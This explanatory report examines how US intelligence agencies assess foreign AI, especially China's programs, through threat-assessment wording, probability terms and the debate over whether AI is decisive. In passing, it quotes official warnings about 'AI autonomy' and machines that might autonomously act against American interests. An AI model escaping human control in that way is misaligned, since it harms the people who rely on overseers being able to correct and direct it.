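# How US intelligence agencies assess frontier AI and China's AI programs

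## Who writes US intelligence on AI, and how it is written

The United States intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse information about foreign powers and other threats, and pass what they learn to the president, Congress, diplomats and military commanders. Its best-known members are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources and has a large staff of analysts, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Since 2023, advanced AI has taken up a growing share of the agencies' work. Policymakers want to know how good foreign AI is, how fast it is improving and what foreign governments, especially China's, plan to do with it. Most of the answers are secret, but outsiders can read a yearly unclassified report, testimony to Congress, speeches, press reporting and most of the rules for how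 analysts write.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one in 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does at least as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks count and how to test for it, so a forecast that a country will "reach AGI" by some year is hard to check unless the forecaster picks one. An executive order of 29 September 2026 instructed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers use that term for systems far beyond human ability, but in the agencies' usage it marks no technical threshold.

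### Using AI, protecting AI, assessing foreign AI

News stories about spies and AI are usually about agencies *using* AI. For example, in *2024 Priorities for the Intelligence Community*, a statement to the House intelligence committee, Emily Harding said that NSA officials use AI to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, and that the intelligence community's office for public information was preparing a chatbot to summarise open material for analysts and cite the originals. In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe described a reorganisation of the agency's technology and purchasing offices to support its use of AI, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*.

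Agencies also protect AI. The NSA founded its AI Security Center in 2023 to guard the AI systems of the national security agencies and the defence industry. In June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA's director a further role in this work through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which has a section on the secure deployment of frontier models.

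*Assessing* foreign AI, the subject here, is a separate job. It means finding out what a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou has built, what the Chinese government intends, and how this affects the United States. Know-how from one of the three activities can help with another, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. An agency could run an excellent translation model and still have nobody who can tell what a Chinese company left out of its published test results.

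### The agencies

Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2004 to coordinate the other intelligence agencies. The director (DNI) oversees all 18 organisations, manages the national intelligence budget, and sets priorities for collection and analysis, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024) explains. Jay Clayton now holds the post, and in October 2026 President Trump also named him to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

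Within ODNI, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes assessments on behalf of the whole intelligence community. Under the U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section, the DNI appoints its members from among senior intelligence analysts and experts in the public and private sectors, and can remove them at will. The council may also hire specialists by contract for particular assessments. The powers to appoint and hire outside experts matter more for AI than for most subjects, because so many of the people who have trained a large model work for private companies. The council's national intelligence officers, each an acknowledged expert in one area, write for the National Security Council, military decision-makers and Congress. They can task any agency with supporting analysis and help decide what the agencies collect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National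 Intelligence Council (NIC)*.

CIA analysts do all-source analysis, combining secret reporting, intercepts, imagery and public information to judge what it all means. The agency states in its brochure *Directorate of Analysis (DA)* that they do not make policy.

Much of the CIA's work runs through mission centers, units that bring spies, analysts and technical staff together to work on one target. In October 2021 the CIA (2021) announced two new centers. The China Mission Center was to unify the agency's work on the Chinese government, and the Transnational and Technology Mission Center was to cover new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health.

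The technology center lasted about four years. In autumn 2025 Ratcliffe folded its functions into other offices that did similar work. The CIA told Congress but made no announcement at the time, and The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency’s cyber espionage division* reported the change the following spring. How much this weakened the study of foreign AI depends on what the center had been doing, and the published descriptions disagree. In 2021 CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology* gave its focus as foreign technological development, which the CIA would study by assessing it. The Record describes a search for technologies that the CIA could use to gather intelligence, rather than assessment work. The original announcement was broad enough to cover both. The closure alone doesn't show that fewer people now follow Chinese AI, because the functions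 moved to other offices, and the size of the CIA's analytic teams is secret.

The other agencies bring narrower strengths:

- The NSA supplies intercepted communications, which other agencies' analysts then combine with everything else.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has its own all-source analysts, who support current military operations and also write long-term assessments of future threats. Foreign armed forces' use of AI falls naturally to them.
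- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research is small and writes mainly for diplomats.
- The Energy Department's intelligence office can call on the national laboratories, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers and employ people who understand computing at that scale.

### What they write, and for whom

The most exclusive product is the President's Daily Brief, a classified daily summary of intelligence for the president and a few senior officials the president chooses. Outsiders cannot tell how often AI appears in it or how well analysts explain the technology.

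A National Intelligence Estimate is slower and more formal. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes the steps. The NIC circulates terms of reference, which set the main questions and assign the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then negotiate over the text, which can take a long time, before the agency heads and the DNI consider it. The result is the community's official position, though an agency that disagrees can have its own view printed in the text or in a footnote. Such dissents can be the most valuable part. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs, the State Department's analysts rightly rejected the main finding on nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department's rightly doubted that Iraq had bought its aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. Estimates are normally classified, so a reader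 outside government who hears that "the intelligence community believes" something about Chinese AI usually cannot tell whether any agency dissented.

The Annual Threat Assessment is the one regular product written for the public as well as for Congress. It is required by section 617 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2021, now in the U.S. Code under the heading "Annual reports on worldwide threats". By the first Monday of February each year, the DNI must send an unclassified report to the intelligence and armed services committees of the House and Senate. The DNI may add a classified annex, but only to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the DNI must also testify about the report in an open hearing, and a closed hearing may follow immediately.

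ODNI does not always meet the deadline. It published its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) on 18 March, more than six weeks late, using information available up to 14 March. According to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, presented the assessment to the Senate intelligence committee the same day, alongside the directors of the CIA, the DIA, the FBI and the NSA.

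The document concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", so an AI danger that analysts expect in 2030 may get little space even if they take it very seriously. The NIC, which prepared the document with all the agencies, also offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". If the public text omits an AI topic, that is therefore poor evidence that the agencies have nothing to say about it.

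### How analysts express doubt

Every analytic product, secret or public, falls under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. The rules grew out of failures such as the same 2002 estimate on Iraq, which used terms of confidence without explaining them, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether intelligence products expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. The current version dates from 2 January 2015 and has since been amended.

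Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine standards of tradecraft. Several of these standards bear directly on AI. Analysts must describe how good their sources are and distinguish what the sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. When a judgment depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain how the judgment would change if it were false. An estimate of a Chinese laboratory's progress based on the number of chips it owns depends on such an assumption. Analysts should also set out alternative explanations, especially for unlikely events that would have very large effects, such as a rival's surprise breakthrough to AGI. They should say when a judgment has changed since the last product and why, and they should not avoid a difficult judgment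 for fear of being wrong.

For likelihood there is a fixed vocabulary. Analysts choose one of two sets of words, and each phrase stands for a range of probability:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
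| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of these ranges are wider than readers might expect from everyday speech. An event that analysts call "unlikely" may have a 40 percent chance of happening, which is high enough to matter for planning.

Analysts' confidence in a judgment is different from the likelihood of the event, though readers constantly confuse the two. Confidence reflects the amount and quality of the evidence, the soundness of the logic and how well the analysts understand the subject, and it is not expressed as a percentage. Take an invented judgment about a rival's AI program: "Country X will very likely train a model as capable as the best American one by the end of 2028." On the scale, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 percent. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence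 level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they might continue: "We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on two sources in a single company and on an assumption about chip supplies."

Even with low confidence, "very likely" here still means that the analysts' best estimate is at least 80 percent, but one good new source could change that estimate a lot. Analysts can also have high confidence that the odds are about even. Suppose the agencies had read the program's internal plans and knew that the outcome depended entirely on whether a new chip factory worked, which even its engineers thought was about as likely as not. The right judgment would then be a "roughly even chance" with high confidence, and more spying would hardly change it until the factory opened.

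Analysts may not follow the scale closely. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the framework. The former analyst argued that analysts favour "likely" and "unlikely" because seven steps require more precision than anyone has about human behaviour, and that four would be enough. This is one person's recollection, with no count to support it, but it suggests some caution about reading exact ranges into every "likely".

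The 2026 edition of the public assessment uses both "likely" and "probably", which mean the same thing on the scale. Other common words are not on the scale. When Gabbard testified that Pakistan's missile development "potentially could include" intercontinental missiles, she gave no probability, and neither does any sentence about what AI "could" or "may" do.

### What the agencies look for, and what they seldom compare

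Analysts can only assess the intelligence that agencies collect, and agencies decide what to collect using a ranking called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence. According to the group's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current rules on 7 January 2021.

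Those rules are in Directive 204, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. The president and the national security adviser decide the top tier. Cabinet departments and agency heads say what they need, and a senior government expert on each topic turns their requests into recommendations for the DNI, who approves the list. Agencies then tag their collection requests and research programs with common codes. ODNI uses the codes to check whether the effort matches the ranking, and the results feed into budgets. A topic that ranks low gets fewer satellites, sources and analysts. The DNI can also change priorities ad hoc when a new issue emerges, which is useful because AI changes quickly. The framework contains classified information, and the full ranking is not public. ODNI prepares a version for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so ministers in those countries can learn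 more about AI's ranking than American voters can.

US intelligence agencies are set up to study foreign countries, which leaves a gap on AI, because judging how far behind China is requires assessing US capabilities too. Comparing US and foreign capabilities is called net assessment, and it has traditionally been the Defense Department's work. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, also restricts what agencies may collect about "US persons", a term that includes American companies. Analysts may read what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, and a company may choose to tell them more, but they can't collect intelligence on its unreleased models as they would on a Chinese laboratory's.

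Gabbard told the Senate in March 2026 that China was the "most capable competitor" in AI. That ranks China above other US rivals but doesn't measure how far it is from the US frontier. An analyst would need to know what US companies have built but not yet released to measure that.

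## What the annual threat assessments have said about AI

Gabbard's phrase "most capable competitor" comes from the Annual Threat Assessment, which she was presenting to the senators that day. The assessment's treatment of AI has changed a lot over three editions. ODNI put AI in a subsection on disruptive technology in 2024, mentioned it only in the chapters on China and Russia in 2025, and gave it its own section in 2026.

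| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the table of contents | "Disruptive Technology" | Neither AI nor technology | "Technological Challenges", then "AI" |
| Main AI passage | Pages 30–31, about 205 words | Page 13, about 115 words | Pages 12–13, about 370 words |
| Main point about China | Its firms lead in surveillance and in voice and image recognition | It has a strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power | It is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the US as leader |
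| Date for China's goal | None | 2030 | 2030 |
| AGI in the main passage | No | No | No |
| Frontier models in the main passage | No | No | Only as "the largest and most expensive models" |
| Loss of human control in the main passage | No | No | Yes, in general terms |
| AI-made disinformation anywhere | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 assessment mentions AGI, so neither supports the view that AGI is near or the view that it is far away. The omission is poor evidence about the agencies' secret work. The three main passages contain no test results and name no AI companies or models.

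### 2024: the "industrial age"

In 2024 ODNI wrote that new machine-learning models were "moving AI into its industrial age". It did not define the phrase, but in the same sentence it referred to "potentially huge economic impacts for both winners and followers", so it probably meant that AI was turning from a research field into a large industry.

The analysts also listed some unintended consequences: misinformation, deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video), AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. Neither later edition covers such a wide range of AI dangers, although this list takes up only half a sentence. The analysts did not explain who might make the viruses or weapons, how much AI would help, or how soon this could happen.

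The analysts gave much more space to medicine, which takes up 66 of the passage's 205 words. They explained that a new drug usually takes more than ten years and billions of dollars to develop, and that AI can save laboratory work by predicting which compounds are dead ends. They added that Chinese researchers call generative AI, the kind that produces new text, images or designs, "revolutionary" for this purpose. This attention to medicine would make more sense in a threat assessment if the analysts saw AI mainly as a source of economic strength, since a rival would benefit from leading in cheaper drug discovery.

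The edition's other mentions of AI are mostly in the chapter on China. The Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance, for detecting and identifying targets, and for autonomous systems. China was also rapidly improving its use of AI and large datasets in intelligence operations. A Chinese state-owned enterprise had signalled that it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI, advanced chips, biotechnology and new materials, so the figure doesn't show how much would go to AI alone.

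The 2024 annual threat assessment had a technology subsection that covered AI, stealth materials and synthetic biology. *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) described AI and biotechnology as a major focus of the whole assessment. The 2025 edition had no technology section. The 2026 edition made technology one of its main chapters, with a separate heading for AI.

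### 2025: a Chinese strategy with a date

ODNI organized the 2025 edition by who poses the threat, starting with criminals and terrorists and then covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI therefore appears only in descriptions of what foreign governments and their supporters do. This structure has no natural place for dangers from the technology itself, such as an accident or a powerful model that anyone can download.

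The central statement on AI is that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies use "almost certainly" to mean a probability of 95 to 99 percent, which here applies only to whether the strategy exists. The analysts did not estimate how likely it is to succeed.

The analysts also left "most influential" undefined. It could mean having the best models, the most users worldwide, or the most say over international rules. The same paragraph mentions China's efforts to win foreign support for its ideas on AI governance, so they may have had rules partly in mind. A country could rank first on one measure and third on another, so in 2030 people will be able to argue about whether China reached its goal.

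As evidence, the analysts pointed to a "boom in generative AI" in China and a large number of Chinese models, without giving a figure. They also repeated word for word a sentence from 2024 calling Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance. That may well still have been true, but these are mostly recognition technologies, and leadership in them is weak evidence of how Chinese firms compared in the language models behind the boom.

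The judgment about China's armed forces is more useful. The assessment says the People's Liberation Army "probably" plans to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people online, generate deceptive information and support attack networks. This is the most specific judgment about AI in the three main passages, because it identifies an actor, a technology and several uses, and gives a probability.

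The analysts described "nascent" Russian AI applications on and off the battlefield, including anti-drone equipment in Ukraine. They judged that using AI in military operations would "probably" improve Russian tactics in a future conflict with the United States or its NATO allies, but did not estimate by how much.

### 2026: a section of its own

ODNI opened the 2026 edition with drug trafficking, followed by other crime, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. The AI section starts on page 12 and is 369 words long by a hand count, a little under 3 percent of a document of roughly 13,000 words. Quantum computing, the other half of the technology chapter, gets about 250 words. Outside that chapter, AI comes up only in passing: once in the foreword, once in a discussion of battlefield surveillance, and once in a line about China's wish to depend less on American technology.

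The discussion of the Arctic is longer than the AI section, at about 430 words, and contains more facts. ODNI reported that Russia has 42 icebreakers, eight of them nuclear-powered, and at least three air bases on the Kola Peninsula. The only figures in the AI section are "21st century" and "2030". Icebreakers are easier to count than AI capabilities, and ODNI can put secret figures in a classified annex, but in earlier years the agencies did publish numbers about China's chips and investments.

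In 2024 ODNI said that the order of topics did not necessarily indicate their relative importance, but the 2025 and 2026 editions omit that sentence. Gabbard explained in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI on 2026 Annual Threat* (2026) that the 2026 order followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, which put the homeland first. The homeland chapter begins with a list of "top concerns": organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI is not on the list, though it could count as part of the competition between major powers. AI's place in the document therefore reflects the president's priorities at least as much as any ranking by analysts.

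Much of the section is introductory. It begins by calling AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and then explains what AI and generative AI are and why advanced chips matter. Only four of its fifteen sentences are mainly about what foreign powers are doing, and two of those, totaling 48 words, are specifically about China.

In the first of the two, the analysts described China as the "most capable competitor" and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as "the global AI leader by 2030". In the second, they listed what is helping China spread the use of AI at home and abroad: a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing international partnerships. Chips are not on the list, although just above it the analysts wrote that chips "underpin the most advanced AI R&D" and that China and other countries want to make their own. They did not explain how close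 China is to doing so, even though it may be short of chips.

The passage on war is even harder to use. AI has "already been employed in recent conflicts" to influence targeting and speed up decisions, but the analysts named neither the conflicts nor the armies, so the users could be adversaries, allies or the United States, and only some of those would be a threat. The analysts called this use of AI "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". Three pages later, in the chapter on military threats, ODNI wrote that "the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". The statements can both be true if AI makes armies faster without changing what they are trying to do, but ODNI did not reconcile them, and a policymaker could quote whichever one suited an argument.

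ODNI also warned about AI autonomy, which it had not done in the main AI passages of the 2024 and 2025 assessments. The office called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". After describing AI's use in weapons design, cyber operations, drones and intelligence analysis, it added that people must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before deploying such systems widely.

That could mean a weapon that selects and attacks a target without a person's approval, or an AI system that works against the intentions of the people who built it, which is what AI safety researchers usually mean by loss of control. The examples around the warning point more towards the first, but the wording is broad enough for both. The warning is also more advice than assessment, because it gives no judgment of which systems might escape control, in whose hands, or how likely that is. The passage therefore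 shows that the subject has reached the public assessment, but shows little about what the agencies believe.

### Probabilities and bare assertions

The 2026 AI section contains no "likely", no "probably" and no "we assess". The agencies had put such words on several AI judgments in the two previous years:

| Edition | Judgment | Likelihood term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Converging new technologies will create breakthroughs | "likely" | 55–80% |
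| 2024 | Governments will use intrusive technologies, including generative AI, to repress critics abroad | "likely" | 55–80% |
| 2025 | China has a strategy to displace the US in AI by 2030 | "almost certainly" | 95–99% |
| 2025 | China's military plans to use language models for deception | "probably" | 55–80% |
| 2025 | Russia's military use of AI will sharpen its tactics | "probably" | 55–80% |
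| 2026 | China aims to displace the US in AI by 2030 | none | none |
| 2026 | AI's impact on every industry will increase | none | none |

A judgment needs more than a likelihood term to be useful. The 2024 forecast of "breakthroughs" named no field and no year, so it would be hard to prove wrong. The forecast about repression is better because someone could check in a few years whether governments had used generative AI for that purpose.

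Some statements in the assessments don't need a probability term. The explanation of generative AI is a definition, and the statement about AI in recent wars reports something that has already happened. Predictions and claims about another government's intentions do need one, because analysts can be wrong about them and readers need to know how sure the analysts are.

The clearest example is China's goal for 2030. The 2025 assessment said China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States as the most "influential" AI power by then, while the 2026 assessment says China "aims to" displace it as "global AI leader". The agencies may have become more certain, they may have come to see the aim as a known fact, or an editor may have shortened the sentence. The standards for analysts call for an explanation when a judgment changes, but the 2026 assessment doesn't explain why it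 dropped "almost certainly" or described the goal slightly differently, so readers can't tell whether the judgment changed.

ODNI was more careful in the section on quantum computing, right after the one on AI. It wrote that no country has yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption, and that the timing is unclear. It could have similarly stated what no country has yet managed in AI and which forecasts the agencies distrust.

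### What the agencies stopped mentioning

The largest omission is disinformation made with AI. In 2024 ODNI described China as experimenting with generative AI in its influence campaigns. It said Russia was making deepfakes and working on ones that could fool experts, and that people in war zones were among the most valuable targets. The agency heads also testified that rapid progress in AI had increased the threat of disinformation before elections, The Cipher Brief reported, with more than 60 due around the world that year.

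The 2025 edition reported that pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors, and fake profiles with AI-generated pictures, to divide Americans over drug use, immigration and abortion. The analysts expected Beijing to feel bolder about such campaigns as AI helped it improve them and avoid detection. They also described Russia's deepfakes as "highly-capable".

The word "disinformation" appears once in the 2026 edition, in a list of Russian tactics unrelated to AI. The AI section mentions that new models can produce realistic video and audio, but only as a reason for worldwide interest in the technology.

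In 2024 and 2025, the chapters on China, Russia and Iran each had a part on "malign influence", meaning covert attempts to sway foreign opinion. The 2026 assessment dropped those parts, including their coverage of AI-made disinformation, in a year with congressional elections in November. Because the change affected foreign influence as a whole, it does not show that the agencies had decided deepfakes were harmless. ODNI did not explain the change, and whether political pressure played a role depends on how independent the assessments are in general.

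Other omissions drew less notice, and the most important may be the judgment on Chinese chips. Manufacturers label chip generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. In both 2024 and 2025 the agencies judged that China could make 7 nm chips with equipment it already had. They expected it to struggle with quality and volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The 2025 edition added that Chinese researchers were trying to reach 3 nm with older machines, and that China had 39.3 percent of the world's capacity for making older logic chips.

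The 2026 edition omits all of that, so readers can't tell from it whether the agencies still think China is stuck. The omitted statements were some of the few about technology in the assessments that an outside expert could check, and they concerned the input that ODNI considers essential for advanced AI.

The 2026 edition also omits the Chinese military's use of AI, which both previous editions covered. The 2025 edition had already dropped the subject of AI-generated viruses and chemical weapons, and the 2026 edition does not bring it back. Its section on weapons of mass destruction attributes possible new biological threats to advances in biotechnology and does not mention AI. The section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI either, which is strange given what Gabbard said on the subject when she presented the document.

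### What Gabbard told the Senate

Her prepared statement (ODNI, 2026) and the transcript of her spoken testimony differ from each other and from the written assessment.

Both versions go further than the assessment on cyber attacks. The assessment says only that AI "has the potential to" influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, a phrase that is not on the probability scale. Gabbard told the senators that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, and "likely" on that scale means a 55 to 80 percent chance. She also said that both attackers and defenders would use AI to work faster and more effectively.

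She was also blunter about autonomy. The assessment includes a general call for human control, but she spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This sounds much closer to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. However, "may" isn't on the scale either, and she didn't describe a system that might behave like this or how it could happen.

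Gabbard said less about China in her spoken remarks than in her prepared statement. The prepared statement, like the assessment, includes China's aim of displacing the United States by 2030. It adds that even if "China does completely overtake the U.S.", using AI on a large scale would still bring risks. That clause may be missing a "not", since the sentence would make more sense with one, and it isn't a forecast that China will overtake the United States. When she spoke, Gabbard left out both the clause and the 2030 aim, and kept only the judgment that China is the most capable competitor. She also cut and reworded passages on other subjects, so the omissions are weak evidence of a change of mind about China.

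In the spoken version, she also began many sentences with "The IC assesses" (IC stands for intelligence community) where the prepared text has a plain statement. She had told viewers at the start that she was presenting the agencies' views and not her own. The added words make clear whose judgment it is, but they don't indicate likelihood. "The IC assesses that China is the most capable competitor" gives no more idea of how sure the agencies are than "China is the most capable competitor" does.

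Her testimony included one concrete AI incident, which is not in the written assessment. In August 2025, she said, "cyber actors" used an AI tool in a data-extortion operation, in which attackers steal information and demand money for not releasing it. The victims were government bodies, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. ODNI's prepared text and the transcript both attribute the operation only to "cyber actors", without naming a country or government, so neither supports Defense One's description of it as run from China. The example also comes just after a sentence about ransomware groups and other non-state attackers becoming bolder, which suggests criminals more than spies.

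Her list of victims closely matches a case that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in August 2025 and attributed to a cybercriminal who had used Claude. If Gabbard meant this case, the only AI-aided attack she described to the senators had already been public for seven months.

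## Is AI decisive or one threat among many?

Whether the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment gave AI enough space depends on what kind of threat AI is. It may be one of several important technologies that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists will use alongside missiles, spies and money. Or it may be decisive, meaning the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain an advantage that outweighed most other threats.

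Whether AI is decisive affects where the agencies should put their limited resources. If it is, they should reassign staff to study Chinese AI laboratories now, before they have firm evidence of danger. If it isn't, reassigning them would give the agencies less warning of threats that already kill Americans.

### The case for one threat among many

The assessment's focus on the coming year is a weak reason to leave AGI out, because ODNI doesn't keep strictly to that year. ODNI's introduction also includes threats where attention now "may help head off greater threats in the future". ODNI projects that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. If analysts can look nine years ahead for missiles, they could try to do the same for AI. They may have better evidence about missiles, since countries have to test them in the open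 and build launchers that satellites can photograph.

A better reason to treat AI as one threat among many is that intelligence agencies study foreign governments and groups, and AI mostly does harm when they use it. North Korea, for example, makes at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime, which pays for its weapons programs, according to ODNI. If AI helped its hackers steal twice as much, the United States would still have to deal with North Korea, and analysts who understood the regime and how it launders money would probably be more useful than experts on language models. The argument fails only if an AI system acts against everyone's wishes, with no foreign government behind it.

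The agencies also have to rank threats, and some are much easier to measure than AGI. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the year to September 2025. In the foreword, ODNI warned against thinking that every problem is "of equal importance to the U.S." and urged readers to "prioritize our efforts". But ODNI wasn't writing about AI in particular, and its advice can support either side. It also warned in the same passage against underrating real threats, and someone who thinks AI is decisive would agree that the agencies should set priorities and put AI first.

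Ranking AGI above other threats is hard without knowing roughly when it might arrive. Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. Jim Mitre of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises governments on security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that the pace of progress was "uncertain and hotly debated". He thinks the United States should plan for AGI, so he had no reason to exaggerate the uncertainty.

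A false alarm could also do harm. Suppose the agencies wrongly told the president that China was a year from AGI. The US government might spend heavily on its own program and skip safety tests to save time. Chinese intelligence would notice the rush, conclude that the Americans were close, and advise Beijing to do the same. The two countries would then be in a dangerous race, although neither had been near AGI when it began. Mitre similarly warned that what countries believe about AGI could become "as critical as the technology itself", and that misjudgments could lead them to build up arms or act pre-emptively. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers written with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI.

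Analysts should assess a rival's progress in AI despite the danger of false alarms, and they should state their doubts clearly. A president who hears nothing about that progress from the agencies will still hear about it from company executives and commentators, who don't have to follow the agencies' rules on sources and uncertainty.

AI competition may not have a single goal. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's own policies have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress besides AGI. Agencies that focused on when China will first build AGI could miss the Chinese gains that matter most before then.

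Some people in the technology industry doubt that anything exceptional is coming. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, names Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November, as the best known of them. They play down AI that improves AI as another step in normal development. They also argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, when the United States could keep it dependent on American ones. That argument may be right, but Nvidia would gain from selling more chips to China, which is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

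### The case that AI is decisive

The opposite argument is that progress will speed up as AI systems take over more of the research that produces better AI systems. A country that is slightly ahead when this happens would pull further ahead, then turn its lead into weapons, cyber operations and economic growth that its rivals can't match. If all this is right, the most important thing an intelligence agency can tell the president is when a rival will reach that point.

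Supporters of this view often cite official bodies, but most of those bodies have endorsed only parts of it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel that advised Congress and the president, published its final report in 2021. *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, the summary of the report's intelligence chapter, is mostly about how agencies should use AI, and sets a goal of making them "AI-ready" by 2025. But the commission also wanted them to collect more scientific and technical intelligence on rivals, hire analysts with stronger technical skills, and appoint an executive for emerging technology within the National Intelligence Council. The summary doesn't mention AGI or AI that speeds up its own development. The commission therefore reached a weaker form of the argument's conclusion without relying on its early steps, on the ground that a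 country should understand its rivals' technology.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that carries on much of the commission's work, took a similar position. Its paper *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* called for a national centre for economic and technological intelligence. It argued that in a rivalry with a near-equal, insight into new technologies and the organisations that use them is "as important as" understanding political and military institutions. That would be a big change for agencies that have spent decades studying politburos and armies. But it gives technology the same priority as those subjects, and AI is only one of the technologies, so it doesn't make a rival's AGI timetable the top priority.

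A third body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), went much further. Congress created it in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that makes suppliers fill defence orders first.

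All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI. USCC's description of its classified briefings from the intelligence community that year is weak evidence that the call wasn't based on secret evidence of a Chinese AGI project. The commission's examples of topics covered included Taiwan, Hong Kong's security law and China's overhead surveillance, but not AGI, and the list wasn't complete. The report's introduction mentions AI once, in a list of industries that China wants to dominate.

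The commission's definition of AGI would also be hard for an intelligence analyst to use, because it contains two different standards. USCC described systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Equalling people in general is much easier than beating the best of them at everything, so a system could meet the first standard and fail the second. An analyst's estimate of when China will have AGI could therefore vary by many years depending on which standard the analyst used.

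Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who backed the 2024 report and discussed its AGI recommendation with Axios (2025), now lead the commission. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has two chapters on China's technology ambitions, one on data and one on China's attempt to control everything AI needs "from wafer to weights", or from chips to trained models. It makes 30 recommendations, ten of them key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The chapter titles suggest broad interest in AI as an industry, but the commission may still support a race to AGI.

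By 2026, AI companies were the most influential supporters of the argument's early steps. Researchers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean using AI to build the next generation of AI, and they call it "full" when models build their successors without human involvement. Rhodium Group names Anthropic as the leading voice of the decisive view. Anthropic argues that full self-improvement may be months away and that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. It warns that if Washington delays tighter chip controls, it risks losing that lead to China.

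Anthropic also wants speed limits on the most advanced AI, because it considers full self-improvement dangerous. It argues that the United States can slow down only if China does too. The president could therefore use an estimate of China's timetable to judge how much time there is for caution. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, started from the same belief that AI is beginning to build AI but concluded that the United States should speed up. Both sides would need a good estimate of how far behind China is. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain from controls that held them back, just as Nvidia would gain from looser ones.

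### How far the evidence supports each step

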